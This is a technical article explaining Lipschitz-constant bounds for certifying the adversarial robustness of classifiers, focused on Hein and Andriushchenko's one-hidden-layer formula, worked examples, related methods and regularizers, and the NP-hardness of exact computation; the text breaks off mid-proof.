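# Closed-form Lipschitz bounds for one-hidden-layer networks, and why they do not carry over to deep, residual and attention-based networks

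## Lipschitz constants and what they prove about a classifier

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Machine-learning researchers took it up because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which drew attention to such examples in image recognition, included a Lipschitz analysis of them. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the input, so an alteration below a certain size cannot change the class, however it was designed.

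Turning that into a guarantee for an actual network requires an upper bound on L. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived an explicit formula for such a bound for networks with one hidden layer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that such a formula is "hard to derive" for networks with more than one hidden layer, which includes most networks in practical use. Many also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or self-attention, which transformers use to relate the parts of a text to each other. Both raise further difficulties.

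### Networks, and how papers count their layers

A classifier of the kind meant here takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a feed-forward network the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction only. A layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, usually adds a constant to each result, and then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation function, to each result separately. The units between the input and the final scores are hidden units, and the number a hidden unit receives before its activation function acts on it is its pre-activation. With one hidden layer of U units, and leaving out the added constants, score j is

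$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{U} w_{jr}\,\sigma(u_r \cdot x)$$

Here $u_r$ is the row of the first weight matrix for hidden unit r, $u_r \cdot x$ is that unit's pre-activation, σ is the activation function, and $w_{jr}$ is the weight of the unit's output in score j.

The two most important activation functions in what follows are ReLU and softplus. ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, replaces negative numbers with zero. Softplus, $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha z})$, is a smooth version of ReLU that gets closer to it as α grows. The slope of a hidden unit is the derivative of its activation function at its pre-activation. For ReLU, the slope is 0 when the pre-activation is negative and 1 when it is positive. For softplus, it rises gradually from 0 to 1, following $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha z})$. Differentiating the formula above gives the gradient $\sum_r w_{jr}\,\sigma'(u_r \cdot x)\,u_r$,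 which depends on x only through the slopes $\sigma'(u_r \cdot x)$.

Authors count layers differently. A one-hidden-layer network has two weight matrices with one activation between them. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, call it a 2-layer network, while Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, call it a single-layer one. The network in a theorem about "two-layer networks" usually has one hidden layer, but it is safer to check by counting the matrices.

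### Why the constant equals the largest gradient

Any statement about a Lipschitz constant presupposes a way of measuring change. The usual choice is a p-norm: for p = 2 the ordinary Euclidean length, for p = 1 the sum of the changes in all coordinates, for p = ∞ the largest change in any single coordinate. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the constant over a set of inputs as the largest value that the ratio

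$$\frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}$$

can approach for two different points x and y in the set. If the set contains all possible inputs, this is the global Lipschitz constant. If it is a ball of radius R around one input, it is a local Lipschitz constant, which can be far smaller and is never larger.

For a function of one variable, the constant is the steepest slope of the graph. With many variables the gradient takes the place of the slope. Let h be a function with a single output, and move from x to x + δ in a straight line. The total change is the sum of the small changes along the way:

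$$h(x+\delta) - h(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla h(x + t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

By Hölder's inequality, the product inside the integral is at most $\|\nabla h\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p$, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. So h changes by at most $\|\delta\|_p$ times the largest q-norm of the gradient on the line. This bound is tight, because a very short step in the worst direction, taken where the gradient is largest, changes h at almost exactly that rate. The Lipschitz constant therefore equals the largest gradient norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, add the condition that the domain be convex, as a ball is, so that the straight line stays inside it.

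A numerical example shows why p is paired with its dual, q. For a gradient of (3, 4), the best step of Euclidean length 1 (p = 2) follows the gradient and gains 5, the gradient's Euclidean length. If each coordinate may move by up to 1 (p = ∞), the best step moves both and gains 3 + 4 = 7, the gradient's 1-norm. If the sizes of the moves may only add up to 1 (p = 1), the best step moves only the steeper coordinate and gains 4, the gradient's ∞-norm.

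For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian (the matrix of all partial derivatives) replaces the gradient. When lengths are Euclidean, the relevant measure of its size is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

ReLU has a kink at zero, where it has no derivative, but a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis proved that the Lipschitz constant still equals the largest Jacobian norm if one assigns to each kink all the weighted averages of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points. An average never has a larger norm than the largest among the Jacobians being averaged, so a search for the maximum can ignore the kinks, as *LipBaB* (2021) notes. Software can still compute the wrong slope where ReLU has a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The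 PyTorch library sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0.

### The certified radius

Suppose a network assigns x to class c, and let j be any other class. The margin between them is $g(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, a positive number, and class j can overtake class c only if g falls to zero. Write $L_j$ for the Lipschitz constant of g. Because g is a difference between two class scores, this is a cross-Lipschitz constant. A perturbation δ can lower g by at most $L_j\,\|\delta\|_p$, so g stays positive as long as $\|\delta\|_p$ is smaller than $g(x)/L_j$. Repeating this for every rival class and keeping the smallest result gives the certified radius:

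$$r = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

No perturbation smaller than r changes the prediction. Weng and colleagues picture the argument as a double cone with its tip on the graph of g at x and sides of slope ±L. The graph must stay inside the cone, and r is the distance from x at which the cone's lower side reaches zero.

The constant only needs to hold where the perturbation can reach, so Hein and Andriushchenko proved the result with the local constant on a ball of radius R around the input. This constant does not bound the classifier's behavior outside the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and the ratio of the margin to the constant. R can be chosen freely, but a small R caps the guarantee, while a large R can raise the constant. Suppose the margin is 2 and the local constant is 2 on a ball of radius 0.5, 2.5 on a ball of radius 0.8, and 4 on a ball of radius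 2. The ratios are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so the certified radii are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Hein and Andriushchenko preferred local constants because an ideal classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions alone would determine the global constant, making it a poor guide to inputs well inside a region.

Some papers use the Lipschitz constant L of the whole list of scores instead of the differences. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) obtains a Euclidean radius of margin/(√2·L) this way. The √2 enters because one score can rise while the other falls, so moving the whole list by a distance of 1 can change the difference between two entries by as much as √2. For other norms, the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor as $2^{1/q}$. This version is simpler but can give a much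 smaller radius than the cross-Lipschitz constant, because two steep scores may rise and fall together, which keeps their difference nearly constant and the cross-Lipschitz constant small.

Such a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues stress that if the network is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

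For a linear classifier the whole argument is exact. Each score is $f_j(x) = w_j \cdot x$, so the gradient of the difference is $w_c - w_j$ at every input, and local and global constants coincide. The radius becomes

$$r = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{(w_c - w_j)\cdot x}{\|w_c - w_j\|_q}$$

With two classes, $w_c - w_j$ = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the margin is 10 and the Euclidean radius is 10/5 = 2. Moving x by exactly that distance against the gradient leads to (0.8, −0.6), where 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0 and the two classes tie. The bound is also exact for other norms. For p = ∞ the radius is 10/7, and lowering both coordinates by 10/7 produces a tie. For p = 1 the radius is 10/4, and lowering the second coordinate by 2.5 produces a tie. The bound is exact because the gradient is the same everywhere. A hidden layer makes the gradient vary with the input, and the largest gradient in a ball may then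 occur at a point off the path of the worst perturbation, so the bound may be loose.

### Why only an upper bound is safe

In practice the true constant is rarely available, so the margin has to be divided by an estimate. Overestimating the constant is safe, but underestimating it can certify a false radius. In the linear example, the true Euclidean constant is 5. An estimate of 50 certifies a radius of 0.2, which is correct but ten times too small. If the estimate is 4, the certified radius is 2.5, which is false because a perturbation of length 2 already produces a tie. In a non-linear network, a radius computed from an underestimate may still be correct, because dividing the margin by the true constant may give a radius smaller than the largest safe one. But the radius is no longer proven, and you can't tell from its value alone whether it holds.

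A small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* pointed out when it introduced such bounds.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much overestimating the Lipschitz constant weakens the guarantee. They compared four quantities that never decrease in this order: the margin divided by a computed upper bound on the constant, the margin divided by the global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. For a network trained in the ordinary way, they estimated the three successive gaps at factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. The first factor is probably somewhat exaggerated, because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, which can only give values that are too low. Even so, for this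 one network and this one way of computing the bound, nearly all of the loss came from the computed bound and hardly any from using a global constant instead of a local one.

### What counts as a closed-form bound

From here on, a closed-form bound means an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant given by one explicit expression in the weights and the input, with no search, recursion over layers or sampling. The 2017 formula for one hidden layer is one. The older product bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, is also a single expression, for any depth, but it does not include the input, so it gives the same value for every image.

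An algorithm can compute an equally safe bound without a closed-form formula. Fazlyab and colleagues, for example, replace each activation function with inequalities that it is certain to satisfy, then use a solver to find the smallest L compatible with them. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve reliably. The result is an upper bound because it holds for everything the inequalities allow, including the network itself. However, each network requires a new optimization, and the result gives little insight into which weights made the bound large.

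LipMIP, a method by Jordan and Dimakis, finds the exact Lipschitz constant. It encodes the on-or-off state of each ReLU unit as an integer variable and uses a solver to search the combinations. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens, it took about 69 seconds on average. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case.

Other methods estimate the Lipschitz constant statistically but do not bound it. Weng and colleagues proposed the best known, CLEVER, which samples gradients at random points near the input and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient norm in that region. It runs on image networks too large for exact search. But Jordan and Dimakis found that its estimate was 37% below the true constant on the ones-and-sevens network, enough to inflate a radius by more than half. On networks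 trained on synthetic data, it was 28% too high. CLEVER cannot support a guarantee because the direction of its error is unknown.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His example adds a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels, with very short, steep ramps instead of jumps so that the function remains Lipschitz. The network behaves almost as before, but nearly every sampled point lies on a flat step where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates a fragile network as extremely robust. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method samples many perturbed images and is therefore likely to escape regions with misleading gradients. That may well be true for ordinary networks, but the argument is only about what is likely, and a certificate must also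 hold for networks where sampling fails.

### Existence, computation and tightness

The complaint that Lipschitz bounds "do not work" for some architecture can mean three quite different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

Some functions have no finite Lipschitz constant. For example, x² has none over all real numbers because its slope grows without limit, though its constant on the interval from −R to R is 2R. Feed-forward networks built from standard layers always have a finite global constant. Standard self-attention, like x², has a finite constant only when its inputs are bounded.

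A network can have a Lipschitz constant that nobody can compute in reasonable time. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

A bound can also be available but so far above the true constant that the certified radius is too small to be useful. How loose the bound is depends on the weights as well as the architecture, and the same expression may be tight for one trained network and forty times too large for another. A tighter bound addresses only this problem. It does not make the exact constant easier to compute, and no finite bound is possible where no finite constant exists.

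## The formula for one hidden layer, derived and tested

Certifying a radius around an input requires an upper bound on the gradient of each score difference over a ball. Hein and Andriushchenko's Theorem 2.1 turns any such bound into a guarantee for any classifier with continuous derivatives, regardless of depth. Their Proposition 2.2 gives the closed-form bound, which applies only to networks with one hidden layer.

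### The guarantee and the choice of R

Theorem 2.1 uses the certified radius from the previous section with a local constant, and then picks the ball that gives the best result. For an input x with predicted class c, write $M_j$ for the margin over class j, and $L_j(R)$ for the local cross-Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius R around x. The certified radius is then

$$\alpha=\max_{R>0}\;\min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{M_j}{L_j(R)}\right\}$$

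The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. For class j's score to reach class c's, δ must be at least as long as $M_j$ divided by the average gradient norm of the score difference along this line. Since the attacker's δ is not known in advance, the theorem replaces this average with the largest gradient norm in the ball, $L_j(R)$.

A larger ball contains more points, so $L_j(R)$ can only rise with R, and the ratio can only fall. The best R is where the ratio meets R, and a binary search finds it. The paper loosely describes the bound on the local constant as decreasing in R, but the bound increases and the ratio decreases. This does not affect the search.

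The theorem requires continuous derivatives, so it does not cover ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues extended it to them by replacing the gradient norm with the steepest one-sided slope in any direction, which exists even at a kink. Starting from the Lipschitz inequality made their proof shorter and gave the 2017 theorem as a special case.

### The squared gradient as a sum over pairs of units

The theorem holds for deep networks too, but it is of no use until someone can bound $L_j(R)$. With one hidden layer, the difference between the two gradients is

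$$\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)=\sum_{r=1}^{U} v_r\,\sigma'(u_r\cdot y)\,u_r,\qquad v_r=w_{cr}-w_{jr}$$

Each hidden unit contributes its own weight row $u_r$, scaled by its slope and by the difference $v_r$ between its two output weights. The squared Euclidean length of a sum of vectors is the sum of all their pairwise inner products, so

$$\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2^2=\sum_{r,m=1}^{U}\beta_{rm}\,\sigma'(u_r\cdot y)\,\sigma'(u_m\cdot y),\qquad \beta_{rm}=v_r v_m\,(u_r\cdot u_m)$$

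The equation is still exact. The numbers $\beta_{rm}$ depend only on the weights, and the point y appears only in the slopes. If $\beta_{rm}$ is positive, the contributions of units r and m to the gradient of the score difference point in similar directions and together make the gradient longer. If it is negative, they partly cancel.

### From slopes to Proposition 2.2

Every point in the ball is y = x + h for some h of length at most R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $u_r\cdot h$ lies between $-R\|u_r\|_2$ and $R\|u_r\|_2$, and it reaches these limits when h has length R and points along $u_r$ or in the opposite direction. The pre-activation of unit r therefore covers exactly the interval from $u_r\cdot x-R\|u_r\|_2$ to $u_r\cdot x+R\|u_r\|_2$.

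Softplus has an increasing slope, so the smallest and largest slopes occur at the two ends of this interval:

$$s_r^-=\sigma'(u_r\cdot x-R\|u_r\|_2),\qquad s_r^+=\sigma'(u_r\cdot x+R\|u_r\|_2)$$

Suppose a softplus unit with α = 10 has a weight row of length 1 and a pre-activation of −0.2 at some input. Within a ball of radius 0.1 around that input, the pre-activation ranges from −0.3 to −0.1, so the softplus slope ranges from 0.05 to 0.27.

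The last step bounds each term of the double sum separately. A term with positive β is largest when both slopes are as large as possible, and a term with negative β does the least to reduce the sum when both slopes are as small as possible. Proposition 2.2 follows:

$$\max_{y\in B_2(x,R)}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2\;\le\;\left[\sum_{r,m=1}^{U}\max\{\beta_{rm},0\}\,s_r^+s_m^+ +\min\{\beta_{rm},0\}\,s_r^-s_m^-\right]^{1/2}$$

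When R shrinks to zero, the two slopes of each unit coincide and the formula gives the exact gradient norm at x. As R grows, $s_r^+$ rises and $s_r^-$ falls, so every term grows or stays the same, and the bound gets looser. For ReLU and softplus, the slopes approach 1 and 0 on very large balls, and the formula reduces to the square root of the sum of all positive β.

### Assumptions and cost

The proposition requires the activation function to have a continuous, increasing derivative. The proof also requires that derivative never to be negative, a condition the proposition omits. For example, a single unit with both weights equal to 1 and the activation $\sigma(z)=z^2/2$ has derivative z. Around x = −5 with R = 1, the derivative ranges from −6 to −4, so the largest gradient norm is 6. The formula squares the upper value, −4, and returns 4, which is too small. Softplus meets all three conditions,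 so the omission does not affect the paper's results.

The assumption that the slope increases is mostly a convenience. The slope of the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises to a peak at z = 0 and then falls, so its largest value over an interval is at the point closest to zero, which need not be an endpoint. Luo and colleagues prove that the peak is 1/4, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. With the correct minimum and maximum slope for each unit, the rest of the derivation still holds. The formula leaves out added constants, which only shift the pre-activations.

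The formula also holds for ReLU, although the proposition as stated excludes it because of its kink. Wherever the gradient of a ReLU network exists, every slope is 0 or 1 and the same sum bounds the gradient, and the kinks cannot raise the Lipschitz constant. For ReLU, $s_r^+=1$ if unit $r$ can be on somewhere in the ball, and $s_r^-=1$ only if it is on everywhere in the ball.

The restriction to Euclidean length matters more. Theorem 2.1 covers all p-norms, but only the squared Euclidean norm expands into pairwise inner products. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) lists this restriction among the limits of the 2017 method. A Euclidean guarantee can be converted to another norm, but the result can be much weaker. If each of 784 pixels may change by up to ε, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of √784 ·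 ε = 28ε, so a Euclidean radius of 1 certifies changes of only 1/28 per pixel.

The computation grows quadratically with the number of hidden units. A layer of 1,024 units has 1,048,576 pairs, or about half as many if one uses the symmetry between r and m. One computes the inner products of the weight rows once per network, but must repeat the weighted sum for every input, rival class and R that the binary search tries. This is feasible for one hidden layer of this size. By comparison, a product of norms takes one calculation per pair of classes, and the result applies to all inputs.

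### A network with three hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the formula compares with other bounds. It has two inputs and three ReLU units with weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and all output weights are 1. The score of the predicted class is

$$g(x)=\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)$$

and the rival class always scores 1. At the input (2, 1) the pre-activations are 2, 1 and −1, so g = 3 and the margin is 2.

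The crudest bound is the sum of the lengths of the three weight rows, 1 + 1 + √2 ≈ 3.41. Multiplying the norm of the output weights by the spectral norm of the first weight matrix gives a bound of √3 · √3 = 3.

The units' own terms in the formula are $\beta_{11}=1$, $\beta_{22}=1$ and $\beta_{33}=2$. The first two rows are perpendicular, so $\beta_{12}=0$. The second and third reinforce each other, with $\beta_{23}=1$, and the first and third oppose each other, with $\beta_{13}=-1$. On a small ball the first two units are on everywhere and the third is off everywhere, so the formula gives √(1 + 1) = √2, which is exact. The third unit can switch on once R exceeds 1/√2 = 0.71, the distance from the input to the line $x_2=x_1$. Its upper slope is then 1 and its lower slope is 0, so the positive terms count in full and the negative term vanishes. The pair (2, 3) enters twice, so the sum is 1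 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 and the bound is √6 = 2.45. Setting R equal to 2/2.45 gives a certified radius of 0.82.

The exact constants come from listing the regions in which no unit switches. Three on-or-off units have eight combinations, of which six occur for some input. The gradient is longest where the first unit is off and the other two are on. It equals (−1, 2) there, so the global constant is √5 ≈ 2.24. That region begins at $x_1=0$, a distance of 2 from the input. On balls with R between 0.71 and 2, the longest gradient is (0, 2), which occurs where all three units are on, so the local constant is 2.

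| Quantity divided into the margin | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over units | 3.41 | 0.59 |
| Product of norms | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Formula of Proposition 2.2 | 2.45 | 0.82 |
| Exact global constant | 2.24 | 0.89 |
| Exact local constant | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The true distance to the decision boundary is 1.41. The shortest successful perturbation moves the input from (2, 1) to (1, 0), and the gradient along this path is (1, 1), with length √2. The steeper gradient (0, 2) occurs only on the other side of the line $x_2=x_1$, which the path does not cross. Theorem 2.1 certifies only 1.00 even with the exact local constant, because it uses the maximum gradient length over the ball.

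Croce and colleagues later derived a guarantee that needs no Lipschitz constant. A ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches, so the exact radius of a linear classifier applies up to the nearest point where a unit switches. In the example this certifies a radius of 0.71, more than the product of norms does. However, they found that the linear regions of ordinarily trained networks were too small for meaningful guarantees, and they had to train networks specifically to enlarge them. To certify more than a tiny radius on an ordinary network, a bound therefore has to hold on balls in which many units may switch.

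### One unit with two slopes at once

The formula overestimates the local constant in the example, giving 2.45 instead of 2, entirely because it treats the third unit inconsistently. It gives this unit a slope of 1 in the positive terms $\beta_{33}$ and $\beta_{23}$, but a slope of 0 in the negative term $\beta_{13}$. No single point of the ball allows both. If the unit is on, the negative term subtracts 2 from the sum, leaving 4, and the gradient has length 2. If the unit is off, the sum is 2 and the gradient has length √2.

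The same thing happens in any network in which a unit's slope can vary and the unit reinforces some of its neighbors while opposing others. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, and so does the number of cancellations that the formula can miss. The bound can also be loose because the formula finds each unit's range separately, although the perturbation that drives one unit to its upper limit may not drive another to its own. This does not loosen the bound in the three-unit example.

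Requiring each unit to keep the same slope throughout would remove the first kind of slack. But we would then have to choose the slopes jointly, and the number of combinations doubles with each unit that can switch. This is consistent with the exact constant being NP-hard to compute.

The lost cancellations can make the formula's bound looser than the product of norms. This happens in a network with four inputs and eight ReLU units, each with output weight 1. Four of the units each read a different single input with weight 1. The other four each have weight −1/2 on one input, different for each unit, and 1/2 on the remaining three. The product of norms is √8 · √2 = 4. This bound is exact, because at the input (1, 1, 1, 1) all units are on and the gradient is (2, 2, 2, 2), which has length 4. On a large ball, the formula includes the positive terms, which sum to 20, but omits the negative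 terms, which sum to −4, so it gives √20 ≈ 4.47. Both are valid upper bounds, so one can compute both and use the smaller.

A bound can also keep some of the cancellation without looking at pairs of units. For networks with two weight matrices, *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. ReLU, for instance, equals z/2 + |z|/2. The linear parts of all units combine into one matrix product in which opposing weights cancel, and only the remainders need a product of norms. For the three-unit network this split gives 2/2 + 3/2 = 2.5, almost as tight as the formula's 2.45. Adjustable parameters control the size of the linear part, and setting them to zero recovers the ordinary product of norms.

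### The formula on trained networks

Hein and Andriushchenko tested their formula on networks with 1,024 softplus units (α = 10), using MNIST (small grayscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes). They trained the networks without regularization and with three regularizers: weight decay, which penalizes large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and their own penalty, described below. For each test image, they computed the guarantee with both the formula and the global bound $\|w_c-w_j\|_2\,\|U\|_2$, where $\|U\|_2$ is the spectral norm of the first weight matrix. The table gives the average ratio of the global guarantee to the formula's local guarantee.

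| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The global guarantee was smaller in every case. At the lowest ratio, 0.13, the formula certifies a radius almost eight times as large, hence the paper's statement that local guarantees are "up to eight times better". For an ordinary MNIST network, the radius is only about 1.4 times as large.

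The paper credits the gain to the use of local constants, but locality is not the only difference between the two upper bounds in the table. The formula uses pairs of units near a given image, while the other bound is a product of two norms. In the three-unit example, the formula gives 2.45 even on arbitrarily large balls, so its whole advantage over the product comes from the pairs. In the eight-unit example, using pairs makes the bound worse, and the formula could be the better bound only on a small ball. The reported ratios do not separate the effect of locality from the effect of using pairs. Tsuzuku and colleagues separated the two for a different network and found that locality alone gained very little.

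Hein and Andriushchenko inferred from the table that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. A later paper, *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023), limits that inference by proving that for any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce, some function has the same boundary and allows Lipschitz-based certification to be tight. With two classes, the distance to the boundary, counted as negative on one side, is such a function. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value at x is exactly the radius to be certified.

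The disagreement is about which function a network should learn. A global constant poorly describes the nearly flat classifier that Hein and Andriushchenko considered ideal. But a classifier with the same boundary can have scores that change at a steady rate, which a global constant describes accurately. The theorem proves that such functions exist, but not that training will find one or that a computable bound will be close to its true constant. For networks trained without regard to their Lipschitz constant, the 2017 pessimism about global constants still seems reasonable.

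### Training for a small cross-Lipschitz constant

A large guarantee needs a large margin and a small cross-Lipschitz constant. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, already enlarges the margins. For the constant, Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty that they call cross-Lipschitz regularization. For a single training example it is

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{l,m=1}^{K}\|g_l-g_m\|_2^2$$

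where $g_l$ is the gradient of score l at that example and K is the number of classes. The full penalty is the average of these values over all training examples. It measures gradient differences at the training points themselves and ignores the balls around them, so it is a proxy for the denominator in Theorem 2.1. It has one property in common with the cross-entropy loss: adding the same function to all scores changes neither of them. That fits the purpose, since such a change cannot alter a prediction.

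On MNIST, the cross-Lipschitz penalty increased both the guarantees and the size of the perturbations an attack needed, with similar or better test error. For one test image of a 1, the attack fooled the networks trained with weight decay and dropout using perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.1, respectively, and the perturbed images still clearly looked like a 1. To fool the network trained with the penalty, it needed a perturbation of length 2.6, which left the image on the border between a 1 and an 8.

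On CIFAR-10, when the training data included randomly cropped, rotated and mirrored images, the penalty did well on test error and resistance to attack, but its guarantees were not significantly better than those of the other methods. Hein and Andriushchenko suspected that a single hidden layer was too simple a model for these images. On a third dataset, photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, they found that dropout gave clearly better predictions and similar resistance to attack, while weight decay and the penalty gave slightly better guarantees. They also applied the penalty to a deep residual network, for which they could measure resistance to attack but had no formula for a guarantee.

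In the table of ratios, the global bound on MNIST captured 69% of the local guarantee without regularization but only 21% with the penalty. The penalty probably reduces gradients near the data more than it reduces the norms of the weight matrices. This would lower the ratio because the local formula takes those gradients into account, while the global bound uses only the product of the norms.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, compared the cross-Lipschitz penalty with a simpler one on convolutional networks, which are designed for images. The simpler penalty is the sum of the squared gradients of all class scores, instead of the differences between them. They measured robustness as the average length of a successful perturbation by the DeepFool attack, relative to the length of the image. On MNIST, when they added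 each penalty in a second phase after ordinary training, the relative length was 0.300 with the cross-Lipschitz penalty, 0.342 with the simpler one and 0.207 with no defense. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.021, 0.034 and 0.012, in the same order.

This outcome is somewhat surprising, because the two penalties are closely related. With $g_l$ again standing for the gradient of score l, expanding the squares gives

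$$\sum_{l,m=1}^{K}\|g_l-g_m\|_2^2=2K\sum_{l=1}^{K}\|g_l\|_2^2-2\Big\|\sum_{l=1}^{K}g_l\Big\|_2^2$$

Apart from a constant factor, the simpler penalty differs only in that it also penalizes changes common to all scores, which cannot change the prediction. In theory, this extra penalty should not help. The strength of the penalties may explain part of the result, since the simpler one also reduced accuracy more on MNIST (98.44% against 98.91%), although it gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jakubovitz and Giryes also object that the cross-Lipschitz penalty requires K(K − 1)/2 gradient differences, 45 for ten classes, instead of K gradients. The identity above answers this objection, because it computes the penalty from the K gradients and their sum. However, their experiments measured robustness only against an attack. A stronger attack might find shorter perturbations, and they computed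 no guarantees.

### How far the guarantees are from attacks

A guarantee is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. To get upper limits, Hein and Andriushchenko approximated the class scores by linear functions and computed the shortest perturbation that would change the class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They then used binary search to scale the perturbation to the real network's decision boundary. For the one-hidden-layer networks, they described the guarantees and the attack distances as "not too far away" from each other.

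The remaining gap combines the slack in the formula, the use of a maximum over the ball in Theorem 2.1, and the attack's failure to find the shortest perturbation. A later experiment by Weng and colleagues gives some idea of the last two. They trained one-hidden-layer softplus networks with the same number of units and computed radii with their sampling method CLEVER instead of the formula. On MNIST the average estimated radius was 0.819, and the strongest attack needed an average length of 1.113. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.219 and 0.253. If the estimates are roughly right, a perfect local constant would bring the Euclidean guarantee to within about a third of the attack distance on these networks, and a better version of Theorem 2.1 could improve it only a little. The estimates may be wrong, however, because CLEVER can err in either direction.

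The gap between the estimated radius and the best attack was much wider for perturbations that may change every pixel by a small amount. On MNIST, the estimated radius was 0.041, against 0.178 for the best attack, which is more than four times as large. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.005 against 0.016. Local constants that work well in Euclidean distance do not necessarily work well in other norms.

Hein and Andriushchenko derived a companion formula for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to each training example. With the Gaussian kernel, the similarity between an input $x$ and a training example $x_r$ is $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_r\|^2}$. They followed the same steps as for the network, with training examples in place of hidden units. They expanded the squared gradient into a sum over pairs, found the range of each factor over the ball, and bounded each term separately. They noted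 that the resulting bound "is not very tight" because bounding the sum term by term is quite pessimistic.

For these classifiers on MNIST, Hein and Andriushchenko reported that with standard regularization the attack needed an average perturbation of 1.91, while the average guarantee was 0.058, about 33 times smaller. With the cross-Lipschitz penalty, the attack distance rose to 3.12 but the guarantee fell to 0.045, so the gap grew to a factor of about 70. Ranking the two classifiers by the formula's guarantees therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by attack distance. With 60,000 training examples, the sum has 3.6 billion pairs, so they could compute the guarantees only for the best setting of each method.

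## Why no efficient method gives the exact constant, even for one hidden layer

The formula of Hein and Andriushchenko overestimates the constant because it can count a unit as on in one term and off in another. An exact method must give each unit a single state, and 1,024 units allow 2^1024 combinations. A shortcut that works for every network is unlikely, because Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is NP-hard. This means that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. No NP-hard problem has such an algorithm if P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

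### Choosing which units are on

The proof translates a problem that was already known to be hard into a question about a network. Given vectors $h_1,\dots,h_d$, the problem is to find numbers $s_1,\dots,s_U$ between 0 and 1 that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(h_i\cdot s)^2$$

This is a convex quadratic function on a cube. Scaman and Virmaux build a network with one input for each vector and one hidden unit for each unknown. The weight from input i to unit r is the r-th entry of $h_i$, and every output weight is 1. If the units have slopes $s_1,\dots,s_U$, the derivative of the output with respect to input i is $h_i\cdot s$, so the sum above is the squared length of the gradient.

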